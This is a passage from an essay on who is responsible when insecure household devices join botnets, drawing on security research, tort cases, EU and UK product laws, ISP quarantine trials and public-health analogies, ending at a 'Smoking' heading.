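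### Malware that spreads and connections for rent

In a DDoS attack, the traffic from many devices adds up, but when malware spreads, one infected device can lead to others. Mirai used each infected device to search for more. KrebsOnSecurity estimated that a cheap camera with its factory settings lasted about three minutes online before Mirai took it over.

Suppose each infection causes an average of *r* further infections that would not otherwise have happened. If *r* is below 1, one infection leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *r*) infections, including the first. That total is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. A device that spreads malware can therefore do several times the damage of one that only sends traffic.

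But *r* counts only infections that would not otherwise have happened, and in a large botnet there may be few of those. If hundreds of thousands of devices are searching, another will soon find the same camera, perhaps within a few minutes in Mirai's case. Nefsky describes a similar argument by Budolfson about climate change, that if one car trip pushes emissions past a threshold, somebody else's trip would have done so an imperceptible moment later.

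The first infected device in a home can determine whether the others get infected. If an owner had not plugged in the television box that let Kimwolf in, the household's other devices might have been safe. The same is true when someone brings an infected laptop to a small office.

When a criminal rents household internet connections, one device can be enough for an entire crime, such as breaking into someone's bank account. If the thief takes $5,000, that device's connection played a part in the whole loss, so there is no reason to divide the loss by two million.

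Without that connection, the thief could probably have used one of the millions of other household connections for rent. On Kagan's approach, the extra harm from one more connection might therefore be small, even though the whole crime went through it. The payments in the bandwidth-sharing request are some evidence of how much difference one connection makes. Companies pay for additional connections, so one more must be worth something to them, if not much, although some of that value comes from customers who do nothing wrong.

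Some people will think the loss matters morally even if the thief could have used plenty of other connections. Budolfson himself sets aside cases where an act directly violates someone's rights. He thinks it is wrong to join a group assault even if the victim would suffer just as much without the extra attacker. The user of a bandwidth-sharing app isn't attacking anybody, but the app gives criminals more direct help than the offline computer or even the laptop does.

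### Whether security advice is worth the effort

Effort counts as well as harm, and it adds up across users just as traffic does. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are usually being sensible. He thought experts treated users' time as if it had no value.

His clearest example is phishing, in which criminals trick people into entering passwords on fake websites. He put losses from phishing in the United States at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Someone earning the minimum wage of the time, $7.25 an hour, would make 33 cents in about 2.6 minutes. Advice on spotting fake sites therefore had to take each person less than 2.6 minutes a year to be worthwhile, even if it prevented every loss.

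Checking web addresses carefully takes much longer than that. Herley valued users' time at twice the minimum wage and calculated that spending a minute a day on it would cost Americans $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses from phishing. The result is similar when measured in time. He estimated that 0.37% of users fell victim each year and assumed that each spent ten hours recovering, which averages 2.2 minutes per user per year, compared with 365 minutes spent checking addresses.

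Users also got far too much advice. The US government's computer emergency team offered 51 tips, each linked to at least a page of text. At two minutes each, reading them all once would take 102 minutes and cost about $25 per user at Herley's rate. He thought experts should drop outdated advice, rank the rest by importance, and aim it at the people most at risk. He did not mean the paper to encourage people to ignore security advice.

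Herley's cost-benefit test leaves out botnet victims. He compares the effort of following security advice mainly with losses to users, and a website owner attacked through someone else's camera isn't one of the users asked to follow that advice. Including such victims wouldn't change his phishing result. The $60 million in phishing losses already includes money that banks refund, as well as what users themselves lose.

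A minute a day of security chores would be justified only if it prevented very large losses to strangers. That minute costs about $88 per user per year. At the small internet provider that van Eeten and Bauer interviewed, at most one customer in 500 had a security problem at any given time. If the chores prevented one infection a year for every 500 users, each infection would have to cost about $44,000 for the chores to be worthwhile. That is far above the guess of $100 per device, and no plausible correction would raise the guess that high.

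Changing the camera's password takes perhaps two minutes, once, which costs 48 cents at Herley's rate. If KrebsOnSecurity is right that an exposed camera is infected within minutes, the new password prevents an almost certain infection and is worthwhile even if spare devices reduce the expected loss to strangers from $100 to $1. Owners don't need to read 51 tips to do this, and the new password also keeps strangers from looking into their living rooms through the camera.

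It is less clear whether to replace a streaming box that is certainly infected. A $50 replacement is worthwhile if the old box would do $100 of damage to strangers, but not if it would do only $1, unless the owner also values protecting the other devices in the house. Here it matters whether Kagan or Budolfson is right about botnets.

Automatic updates should do better than most advice because the user doesn't have to remember anything. If they install overnight and take ten minutes of the laptop owner's time a year, that time is worth about $2.40. If they also lower the yearly chance of an infection by one percentage point, they are worthwhile when an infection would cost everyone, including the owner, more than $240. The guess of $100 for strangers isn't enough by itself, but an owner who uses the laptop for banking could easily lose the other $140.

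If the updates waste an hour a year, the same calculation requires a loss of $1,450, and the owner's complaint becomes more reasonable. An assistant could often reduce the wasted time by scheduling restarts overnight, which would help strangers more than a lecture the owner ignores.

Herley also warned against describing the worst case as if it were the usual one. An assistant would make that mistake if it answered the laptop request by describing a 31-terabit attack, because the laptop will probably never take part in one. A one-sentence warning about the camera's factory password takes a few seconds to read and addresses a nearly certain danger. Even a warning that short would waste the user's time if the computer is offline, and an assistant that answers many people would repeat that waste many times.

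## Responsibility when a criminal does the damage

A criminal hijacks a camera, chooses a website and orders the attack, usually for money, while the camera's owner has only left a password unchanged. Many people would hold the criminal alone responsible for the damage. If they are right, leniency toward the owner is easier to defend, even if the owner was careless.

### The criminal's free choice

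The best-known defense of this view is in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In one of their examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. If a breeze spreads the flames to a forest, the smoker has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused the forest fire, even though there would have been no flames without the cigarette.

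Hart and Honoré held that a free, deliberate and informed act, done in order to bring about the harm, normally breaks the chain of causation between anyone's earlier mistake and the harm. The rule has practical appeal because without it, people might have to answer for every crime that their ordinary conduct made easier, and a shop that sold a kitchen knife would share the blame for a stabbing.

The botnet's operator resembles the stranger with the petrol, at least when ordering an attack. The infection fits the example less well because Mirai's automatic scans were already running when many owners plugged in their cameras. For those owners, the scanning was more like a breeze already blowing. The order to attack a website is still a new and deliberate act, so by Hart and Honoré's rule the operator causes the attack.

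But Hart and Honoré accepted that people can be liable for carelessly giving someone else an opportunity to do harm. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief took jewellery, and the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable for the loss. The thief acted freely, but theft was exactly what the decorator should have guarded against. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, has a similar rule: if the likelihood of a crime is what makes someone's conduct careless, the crime does not prevent them from being liable.

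So the criminal's free choice doesn't automatically excuse the camera's owner, but the owner isn't necessarily liable either. The decorator was working for the person who lost the jewellery, while the camera's owner has no agreement with the website and has probably never heard of it.

### Keys left in a car

Courts have had to decide what careless car owners owe to people hurt by thieves who steal their cars. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in an alley in Washington, D.C., with the key in the ignition. A thief drove it away and ran someone over, and a federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable. A traffic rule required drivers to lock unattended vehicles, and the judges thought it existed to protect people in the street.

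The California Supreme Court decided the other way in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). It reasoned that leaving the key in a car makes theft more likely but gives the owner no particular reason to expect the thief to drive badly. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the same court upheld a verdict against people who had left a two-ton truck overnight in a run-down area with the keys in it. A thief there was more likely to be drunk, and a truck is harder to drive than a car and does more damage.

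Courts elsewhere have also been reluctant to hold owners liable. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), the English Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a bus company after a thief took an unattended minibus and killed a cyclist. In *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers drove off in an unlocked car that a garage had left outside with its keys in it, and one suffered a severe brain injury when the car crashed. A majority of Canada's Supreme Court accepted that the garage could have foreseen a theft, but found too little evidence that it should have foreseen the injury.

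Foreseeability counts more heavily against the camera's owner than against most of these defendants. A car thief usually hopes to avoid an accident, but criminals take over cameras to attack websites or rent out the connection, so anyone who can foresee the hijacking can also foresee that it may harm strangers.

The camera's owner has better defenses than the truck's owner on other points. A stolen truck can kill a pedestrian by itself, while one camera usually contributes a tiny part of an attack. Courts are more willing to award damages for a broken leg than for a shop's lost sales. Almost everyone knows about car thieves, but many people have never heard of botnets.

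These judges were deciding who should pay after an accident, so someone can agree with the English decision and still think bus drivers should take their keys with them.

### Negligent enablement

Some legal scholars want to hold companies liable for making computer crime easy. In *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (2005), Rustad and Koenig proposed a limited duty of care that would require internet providers to remove or block ongoing wrongdoing. In *The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime* (2005), they proposed holding software companies liable for products with known flaws that criminals exploit. They complained that these companies used one-sided license agreements to push the cost of insecurity onto their customers.

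Rustad and Koenig also applied the idea to companies that hold sensitive personal information. They relied on a test from the American judge Learned Hand, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The test resembles the cost formula for updates and passwords, but it also counts strangers' losses.

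None of these proposals is aimed at home users, and American courts have mostly not imposed this much responsibility even on companies. According to *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025), developers usually don't have to pay for financial losses their faulty code causes other people. A website owner who loses a day's sales to a botnet can therefore often sue only the criminal, who is hard to find.

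### Causing harm, taking risks and failing to prevent a crime

The criminal causes the attack on the website, but the camera's owner exposes other people to a risk by putting the camera online with its factory password, whether or not anyone ever hijacks it. Similarly, a drunk driver who gets home without hurting anyone has still done wrong. Hart and Honoré's rule concerns who caused the damage, so it doesn't clear the owner of wrongly exposing others to risk.

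The owner could reply that people are normally entitled to assume that others will obey the law. This is a good reply for the shop that sells kitchen knives, since nearly all its customers just want to cook, but a bad one for the camera, which automated scans will probably find within minutes. It works better for a laptop behind a home router, where an attack is less certain, though it gets weaker as the software ages.

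Failing to prevent a crime is usually less serious than creating the opportunity for it. Suppose a neighbor recognizes the streaming box as an infected model and doesn't mention it. The neighbor could have helped prevent the attack, but didn't create the opportunity for it.

Turning off updates is harder to classify because the laptop's owner takes an action, but that action ends a protection. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993) that it matters who provided the protection. People who stop giving their own help may merely be allowing harm, while people who remove a barrier that someone else put up may be doing harm. The manufacturer writes the updates, which suggests that the owner does harm by turning them off, but the updates run on the owner's machine and use the owner's time. The classification probably shouldn't decide the case,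 since strangers face the same risk either way.

The user of the bandwidth-sharing app lets a company send strangers' traffic through their connection in return for money. This is closer to handing car keys to a rental firm that may not check its customers than to leaving a car unlocked. Criminals who use the connection are still responsible for what they do, but the user has supplied something they need.

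### What owners can know

It would be unfair to blame people for missing an infection they had no practical way to detect. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) points out that most connected gadgets have no screen to display a warning and can't run standard antivirus programs.

Owners in Japan can check for infected devices on a free website called "am I infected?", which researchers launched in 2022. It checks whether the user's internet address has recently turned up in traps that record malware's scans, and looks for devices with known flaws. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that 114,747 people had used the site by May 2024, and that it found malware for 171 of them and vulnerable devices for another 417. These people chose to use the site, so the true rates among Japanese households could be quite different. The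 site can also miss malware that doesn't scan much, so it might not detect a device that quietly relays strangers' traffic.

Of the 171 users with malware, 67 came back for another check, and 59 of those had improved. Among the 417 with vulnerable devices, 151 came back and 75 had improved. Sasaki and colleagues asked what had gone wrong for the rest. Some people couldn't work out which device was at fault or didn't know how to fix it, and others objected to paying for a replacement.

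Owners may still be to blame for an earlier choice that led to the infection. If the camera's setup screen asked for a new password and the owner skipped it, the owner had a fair chance to avoid the problem. The buyer of a certified streaming box with hidden malware had no such chance. The buyer of an unofficial box is somewhere in between, because most people would suspect piracy when offered hundreds of channels at a very cheap price, but wouldn't expect the box to attack a website.

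Blame becomes easier to justify after a credible warning. An owner who knows that a device is infected and keeps it plugged in is choosing to leave strangers at risk. But warnings often look like scams. About 8% of the people who evaluated the Japanese service complained that its emails seemed untrustworthy. Someone who deletes an unexpected email about a virus may be following the usual security advice.

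### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Lawyers and economists call that party the least-cost avoider, who may have done nothing wrong.

For factory passwords, the least-cost avoider is almost certainly the manufacturer. Suppose a company sells a million cameras with the same password, and each owner needs two minutes to change it. Changing them all would take over 33,000 hours, and many owners would never do it. If the company's engineers could give every camera its own password with 2,000 hours of work, they would protect every buyer in a fraction of the time.

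Manufacturers have had little reason to do this work. Moore's *Introducing the Economics of Cybersecurity* compares secure software to good used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for good ones, so sellers of good cars leave the market. Even buyers who could recognize a secure camera might not pay more to protect strangers. *Superspreaders* (Rodríguez, Noroozian and colleagues, 2021) describes an emerging consensus that governments have to correct these incentives.

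Calabresi's approach works less well for the XCPE streaming boxes, whose manufacturer apparently built the back door itself. That company could have avoided the harm cheaply, but it was profiting from the harm. A law that relies on such a company's cooperation won't achieve much unless it also covers the importers and shops that sell the boxes.

### What product security laws require

The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to most connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. Manufacturers must give each device its own password or have the user choose one. They must also tell people how to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law doesn't set a minimum period for updates, so a company can comply by stating a very short one. Importers and retailers have duties too. The maximum fine is £10 million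 or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

A new camera that complies with British law shouldn't have a publicly known factory password. The rules help less with the other requests, because they exempt ordinary laptops and because a unique password doesn't protect against malware that the manufacturer installed.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader and covers software and hardware, including laptops. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They will also have to fix flaws for at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. Fines for breaking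 the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue.

The Act requires manufacturers to limit the harm their products do to the availability of services on other devices and networks, which protects the owner of a distant website as well as the buyer. It also requires them to turn on automatic security updates by default, where such updates are appropriate, and to give users an easy way to turn them off. European lawmakers therefore considered a case much like the laptop request and left the decision to the user.

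The law's easy opt-out from automatic updates is some evidence against treating the laptop's owner as a wrongdoer just for using it, but it doesn't prove that turning off updates is harmless. Lawmakers have to write one rule for many products, including machines on which a badly timed update could be dangerous, and they may have needed to allow an easy opt-out to make automatic updates acceptable.

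Products already on the market before December 2027 are mostly exempt from the Act's main duties, although manufacturers must report exploited flaws in them. Since 1 August 2025, an older EU law has required wireless products that connect to the internet not to harm networks. Still, the cameras and boxes already in people's homes will remain in use for years.

A separate EU directive on product liability will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for harm caused by a manufacturer's failure to supply security updates. A hacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, contrary to the argument that someone who freely chooses to do wrong takes all the responsibility. The directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data suffered by individuals, so it won't compensate a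 company for sales it lost while its website was offline.

### How infections cluster among internet providers

Internet providers didn't make the insecure devices, but all the devices' traffic passes through their networks. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues studied 138 million internet addresses that had contacted a spam trap between 2005 and 2008. A spam trap is a set of email addresses that nobody uses, so nearly everything it receives is spam. Botnets sent most spam at the time, so the internet addresses were a reasonable guide to where infected computers were.

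Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses worldwide, and 50 accounted for more than half. This is encouraging for anyone who wants providers to act, because governments would need to deal with a few dozen well-known companies instead of thousands of small ones.

Providers of similar size could differ a hundredfold in their number of infected machines, and often differed more than tenfold within a single country. Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that providers have a lot of freedom in how much they do about botnets. Large providers did slightly better per customer than small ones, contrary to a common belief in the industry. Providers that earned more from each customer did no better than the rest.

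The figures are old and date from when infected computers were a bigger problem than infected cameras. Several machines can share one internet address, and one machine can use several addresses, although the pattern held in checks for this. More recent data also point to providers. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that 87.6% of the addresses with Mirai infections between 2016 and 2018 belonged to home and small-business broadband networks.

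### The quarantine trial

Çetin and colleagues then tested what happens when a provider acts on an infection. They worked with a European provider that has several million customers and receives daily reports of hijacked devices from the nonprofit Shadowserver. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, an email, or no notice for two weeks.

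Customers in quarantine could reach only 41 websites, including banks, webmail and a forum for elderly people. If they tried to go anywhere else, they saw a page explaining the infection and listing steps to remove it. They could normally end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about the steps they had taken. The email contained the same advice but did not restrict the connection.

| | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
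|---|---|---|---|
| **Quarantine** | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| **Email only** | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| **No notice** | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine clearly helped, while the email had no detectable effect. But most of the infections would have disappeared anyway. After two weeks, 37 of the 40 quarantined customers had clean devices, compared with about 30 if they had done only as well as the customers who heard nothing. Faster cleanup is probably just as important, because a device infected for one day instead of three can take part in fewer attacks.

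Mirai stays in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it. That explains some of the recoveries that happened without any notice being sent, but not why the devices stayed clean. When the researchers restarted seven vulnerable devices in the lab and put them back online, six were reinfected within an hour on average, and a router in under two minutes. Yet only 5 of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial were infected again in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

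Many customers misunderstood the problem, though they often solved it anyway. About a third of those in quarantine said they had run antivirus software on their computer, which does nothing for a camera. Around 40% mentioned disconnecting a device, which works.

The trial had only about 40 people in each group and covered one provider and one family of malware. The researchers also had to infer that a device was clean from its absence in three sources of infection data. To be careful, they counted customers who reappeared in the data within the next three weeks as still infected.

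Quarantine also burdens people who did nothing malicious. Of the 137 customers quarantined during and before the trial, 22 told the provider they couldn't work because of it. Providers pay for the staff who take the angry calls, and may lose customers to rivals that leave infected devices alone. Few providers had adopted quarantine when Çetin and colleagues wrote, and the researchers suggested that governments might have to make providers liable. Moore recommends subsidizing the clean-up instead, which would spare providers from paying for a problem that mostly starts with other companies' products.

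### Later studies of warnings

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* did not settle whether emailing customers is useless or just less effective than quarantining them. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) studied customers whose servers criminals could use to amplify DDoS attacks. Of the customers who were quarantined, 87% fixed the problem, as did 76% of those who were emailed and just over half of those who were not notified.

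Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, tried to repeat the Mirai trial with 177 customers in the Netherlands. A fault in the provider's mail server left only 16 people in the email group. Among the customers they interviewed, 35 of the 39 in quarantine were clean after two weeks, compared with 8 of the 11 who got an email and 23 of the 45 who got no notice. Email may therefore work better than the first trial suggested, but a group of 11 is too small to confirm it.

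Of the 50 interviewed customers who had received a notice, 46 took at least one of the five recommended steps, but only 12 took all five. Just 11 gave a reason involving other people. Most of those in quarantine wanted their internet connection back. A warning that mentions only strangers may therefore persuade fewer people to act than one that also mentions something they want for themselves.

In the trial, Rodríguez and colleagues waited two weeks before telling the control group about its infections. They reasoned that the delay would do customers little harm because Mirai is mostly used against third parties, and they judged that better protection for everyone in the future outweighed the drawbacks. They may well be right, but the third parties had no say in the delay, just as they have no say in a camera owner's choice of password.

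Newer malware can be much harder to remove. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* compared 760 customers with different infections. QSnatch, which infects home storage devices, survives a restart, and 30% of its infections were still there after 180 days. The manufacturer's instructions involved 84 actions. The provider reduced these to nine steps, which most of the owners interviewed didn't find very hard, but most of those owners had strong technical skills. Someone who bought a storage device to keep family photographs might reasonably give up.

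More detail about the danger doesn't necessarily make a warning more effective. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports a trial with 1,359 German website operators whose sites were leaking information. Letters worked better than emails, by up to 25 percentage points. Describing the danger in more detail didn't improve the emails and made some of the letters less effective. Households may respond differently from website operators, so this is only a reason for caution about long warnings.

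In Japan, the government scans for vulnerable devices and gives internet providers the addresses. When researchers asked the providers what would help, 69% wanted the public to understand the risks better, according to *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022). A third wanted a way for customers to check that a warning came from their provider.

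### Removing malware without the owner's consent

Governments sometimes remove the malware themselves. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware from hundreds of American routers that hackers backed by the Chinese government were using to hide their activity. Most of the routers were so old that their manufacturers no longer updated them. A federal court had approved the operation without the owners' consent, and many owners learned about it only afterwards.

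Two weeks later the department announced a similar operation against Russian military intelligence, which was using routers that still had publicly known administrator passwords. The FBI deleted the malicious files and temporarily changed the routers' settings to keep the hackers out. A factory reset would undo those changes and leave a router as vulnerable as before, unless the owner also set a new password.

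The FBI entered private property, and someone who takes Feinberg's view of personal sovereignty might object to that. But Feinberg made exceptions for emergencies and for other people's comparable rights, and these routers were helping foreign hackers reach other targets. The FBI also removed something the owners had never chosen to have. Turning updates back on for a laptop owner who had deliberately turned them off would be harder to justify.

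Government operations to clean up infected devices require careful investigation and a court's approval, and a mistake could break a device or expose private data. American judges also can't authorize the FBI to clean up millions of television boxes in other countries. These operations are therefore a useful last resort for some serious infections, but they cost much more than protecting a device with a decent password.

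### What is left for the owner

The case for placing the duty on manufacturers and providers is very strong. A manufacturer can protect a million devices with one design decision, knows far more about the product than its customers do, and profits from the sale. Owners can't see most infections and often can't tell which device has one, so even conscientious people waste effort on the wrong computer. Blaming owners for botnets may also let companies off too lightly, because a factory password shared by a million devices then looks like a million separate failures by customers. Çetin and colleagues expected action by providers to be much more likely to succeed than educating millions of users.

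On this view, ordinary people should be able to buy a camera, plug it in and forget about it, just as they use an elevator without inspecting the cables. That is probably the right goal for the law. It would also save users the time that Herley thought security experts were wasting.

A safe default protects strangers only as long as the owner keeps it. If a manufacturer gives a camera its own password and the user replaces it with "1234", the manufacturer has done its part, and the easiest way to avoid the harm is for the user not to make the change. The same is true of someone who turns off automatic updates and has no plan to install them by hand. People who ask an assistant for help with such changes bear more responsibility than those who never touched the settings, whatever share falls on the assistant.

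Many existing devices also never had safe defaults, and their owners need to act before the law takes full effect in December 2027. The camera's owner should take two minutes to set a password now, even though the manufacturer should have made this unnecessary. The owner of the streaming box has no duty to discover hidden malware, but should unplug the box after a credible warning. If the owner can't easily afford a replacement, it would be fairer for the seller to pay for it.

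Better product design wouldn't solve the problem with the bandwidth-sharing app, because the app exists to relay strangers' traffic. The company that runs it should check its customers, which it can do far more easily than the user can. But if it doesn't, only the user can stop criminals from using that connection, and doing so means giving up a little money. People who lend their bank accounts to strangers are in a similar position, and some of them face legal penalties.

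## Comparable cases in health

Doctors and health officials have dealt for much longer than security engineers with private choices that endanger strangers. People who skip a vaccine, take leftover antibiotics, smoke, or ride a motorcycle without a helmet can argue that they are deciding about their own bodies, which is a stronger claim than owning a camera. Many governments still restrict all four, for different reasons, and some of those reasons apply to insecure devices much better than others.

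| Choice | Who else bears the harm, and how | How likely the harm is | Does the person know? | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skipping a vaccine** | People without immunity, through infection | Low where most people are immune, high in an outbreak | Partly | Schools require it, often with exemptions |
| **Taking antibiotics needlessly** | Future patients, through resistant bacteria | Tiny per course, but it adds up | Rarely | Prescription |
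| **Smoking** | People nearby, through smoke; insurers and taxpayers, through shared bills | High for people who live with a smoker | Usually | Indoor bans and taxes |
| **Riding without a helmet** | Insurers and taxpayers, through shared bills | Low per trip | Usually | Helmet laws in some places |

### Vaccination and herd immunity

Vaccination against a contagious disease protects the vaccinated person and usually makes them less likely to infect others. If enough people are immune, each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and outbreaks die out. This effect, called herd immunity, protects babies who are too young for the vaccine, people with weak immune systems, and the few for whom the vaccine didn't work.

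Suppose each case infects *R* people when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects *R*(1 − *v*) people. That number falls below 1 when *v* is greater than 1 − 1/*R*. Estimates of *R* for measles usually range from 12 to 18. With an *R* of 15, the threshold is about 93.3%. Two doses of the measles vaccine protect about 97% of people, so about 96% of the population would need both doses.

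The United States is below that level. Coverage among kindergartners has fallen to 92.4%, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). If the whole population had that coverage, about 89.6% of people would be immune and each case would infect about 1.6 others. Coverage varies widely between communities, though, and measles spreads fastest where unvaccinated families live close together.

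By 3 December 2026 the United States had 6,943 confirmed measles cases for the year, about three times the total for 2025 and the most since 1991 (Xinhua, *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026*, 2026). Hospitals admitted 775 patients, and 12 people died. The count had risen by 904 in nine days (Parkinson, *Measles Update*, 2026). On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles-free status that the United States had held since 2000. Mexico lost its status too (PBS News, *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status*, 2026).

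The decision to skip a measles vaccine often affects someone other than the person who makes it. About 97% of the American patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status, but the unvaccinated include babies and children whose parents decided for them. The other 3% comes to about 200 people who did get the vaccine. Early in the year, Ralph Abraham, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), seemed to think that people who refuse the vaccine mostly harm themselves. He called losing the measles-free status the "cost of doing business" and emphasized "personal freedom", according to CIDRAP's *US measles cases soar to 588 so far this year* (2026).

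It is hard to measure how much one person's vaccination helps others, because careful communities differ from careless ones in many ways. In *Effect of Influenza Vaccination of Children on Infection Rates in Hutterite Communities*, Loeb, Russell and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem by running a randomized trial in 49 Canadian farming colonies, whose members live close together and fairly isolated from everyone else. Children aged 3 to 15 got a flu vaccine in some colonies and a hepatitis A vaccine, which doesn't protect against flu, in the rest.

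The researchers then counted flu cases among people who had received neither vaccine. In the flu-vaccine colonies, 39 of 1,271 caught flu (3.1%), compared with 80 of 1,055 in the others (7.6%). After adjustments, vaccinating the children lowered these people's risk by about 61%, although the true figure could plausibly be from 8% to 83%. There is no comparable trial for device passwords.

Herd immunity also gives people an incentive to free ride. In a town where nearly everyone else is immune, a person gets most of the benefit of vaccination without the sore arm or the small risk of side effects. August, Dao and Kim's model of software updates includes the same incentive.

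### The duty to vaccinate

Some philosophers who usually defend personal liberty think governments may make vaccination compulsory. Jessica Flanigan (2014), in *A Defense of Compulsory Vaccination*, compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air to celebrate a holiday. The bullet will probably land harmlessly and the shooter means no harm, but a ban is fair because nobody is entitled to impose a deadly risk on bystanders.

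The shooter does something, while a person who declines a vaccine stays as they were. The camera's owner is more like the shooter in this respect, since the danger starts when they put the camera online. But a falling bullet can kill, whereas a hijacked camera mostly causes people to lose money and time.

Flanigan's comparison works best if one person's refusal makes a real difference to the risk. In *A Libertarian Case for Mandatory Vaccination*, Jason Brennan (2018) tries to avoid that assumption by arguing that people have an enforceable duty not to join others in imposing an unjust risk, even if their own part changes nothing. In his best-known example, a firing squad is about to shoot an innocent child, and any one of the bullets would kill. Someone who joined the squad would make no difference to the child but would clearly do wrong.

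If Brennan is right, a camera's owner can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the botnet has plenty of other devices. But the extra shooter knowingly joins the squad, so the example fits best if the owner has ignored a credible warning. In earlier work on voting, Brennan limited this kind of duty to cases where staying out requires little sacrifice. Such a duty would cover changing a password, but perhaps not replacing an old laptop.

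Alberto Giubilini (2019) argues in *The Ethics of Vaccination* that communities have a duty to reach herd immunity and that fairness requires each person to contribute, much as each person owes taxes even though one missing payment would make no noticeable difference to the treasury. Vaccination suits this argument because each person's share is clear and can be completed, with two doses in the case of measles, whereas a laptop's owner has to keep installing updates.

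The main objection to compulsory vaccination is that it puts something into a person's body. Courts have protected the body even when a life was at stake. In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), a Pennsylvania judge declined to order a man to donate bone marrow to his dying cousin, although the judge thought the man's refusal was morally indefensible. Michael Kowalik argues in *Ethics of Vaccine Refusal* (2022) that a mandate would be wrong even for a vaccine with no medical risk, because the mandate treats a healthy natural body as a defect.

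This objection doesn't rule out vaccine mandates. A quick injection is a much smaller burden than donating bone marrow, and in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine for refusing a smallpox vaccine. But the objection explains why only a serious danger can justify a mandate and why many mandates allow exemptions.

A laptop's owner has an interest in privacy and in deciding how to use the laptop, but a software update doesn't intrude on the owner's body as an injection does. (A pacemaker that needs new software is an unusual exception.) It should therefore take less danger to strangers to justify pressing someone to update a laptop than to accept an injection. But the danger from one laptop is usually smaller too, so this difference doesn't settle how to handle the laptop request.

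### Antibiotics

An antibiotic kills the bacteria it works on and leaves any that resist it. The survivors multiply with less competition, and some can pass their resistance to other bacteria. As resistant bacteria spread to other people, the drug gradually stops working, even for patients who have never taken it.

Taking leftover antibiotics for a cold doesn't help, because colds are caused by viruses and antibiotics don't affect viruses. It does contribute to antibiotic resistance, which can make a future patient's infection harder to treat. The person who took the pills never meets that patient, and the patient could not trace the infection back to them. Of the four health cases, this one is closest to the infected streaming box, because the harm to others is hidden.

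Some of the harm from antibiotic resistance falls on the person who takes the antibiotic. Costelloe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care on Antimicrobial Resistance in Individual Patients*, combined studies of urinary infections. Patients who had taken an antibiotic had about 2.5 times the odds of carrying bacteria resistant to it within two months, and about 1.3 times the odds within a year, compared with patients who had not. A doctor can give a patient a selfish reason to avoid unnecessary pills, just as an assistant can tell the owner of an insecure camera that strangers might look into the living room.

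In *Enumerating the Economic Cost of Antimicrobial Resistance per Antibiotic Consumed*, Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues (2018) estimate that antibiotic resistance costs the United States 10 to 60 cents per dose, depending on the drug. At the top of that range, a course of 14 doses costs society $8.40. That is trivial compared with the benefit of curing pneumonia, but not worthwhile for a cold, which antibiotics don't treat. The estimate is also an average, and like a botnet's damage divided by its number of devices, it may be higher or lower than the cost of one more course.

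Flanigan's *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) argues that adults should be free to buy most medicines without a prescription. Patients may refuse a treatment their doctor recommends, even if refusing will kill them, and she thinks the same authority over their own bodies entitles them to take drugs their doctor advises against. But she makes an exception for antibiotics, because misusing them endangers other people. It is therefore consistent to defend people's very strong right to take risks with their own health and still accept limits on antibiotics.

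A prescription rule lets sick patients get antibiotics but requires approval from someone who knows about resistance. However, Fleming-Dutra, Hersh and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Prevalence of Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions Among US Ambulatory Care Visits* that about 30% of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions were inappropriate. Doctors have reasons to please the patient they are seeing, and the future patients who would benefit from a refusal are not present.

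### Smoking

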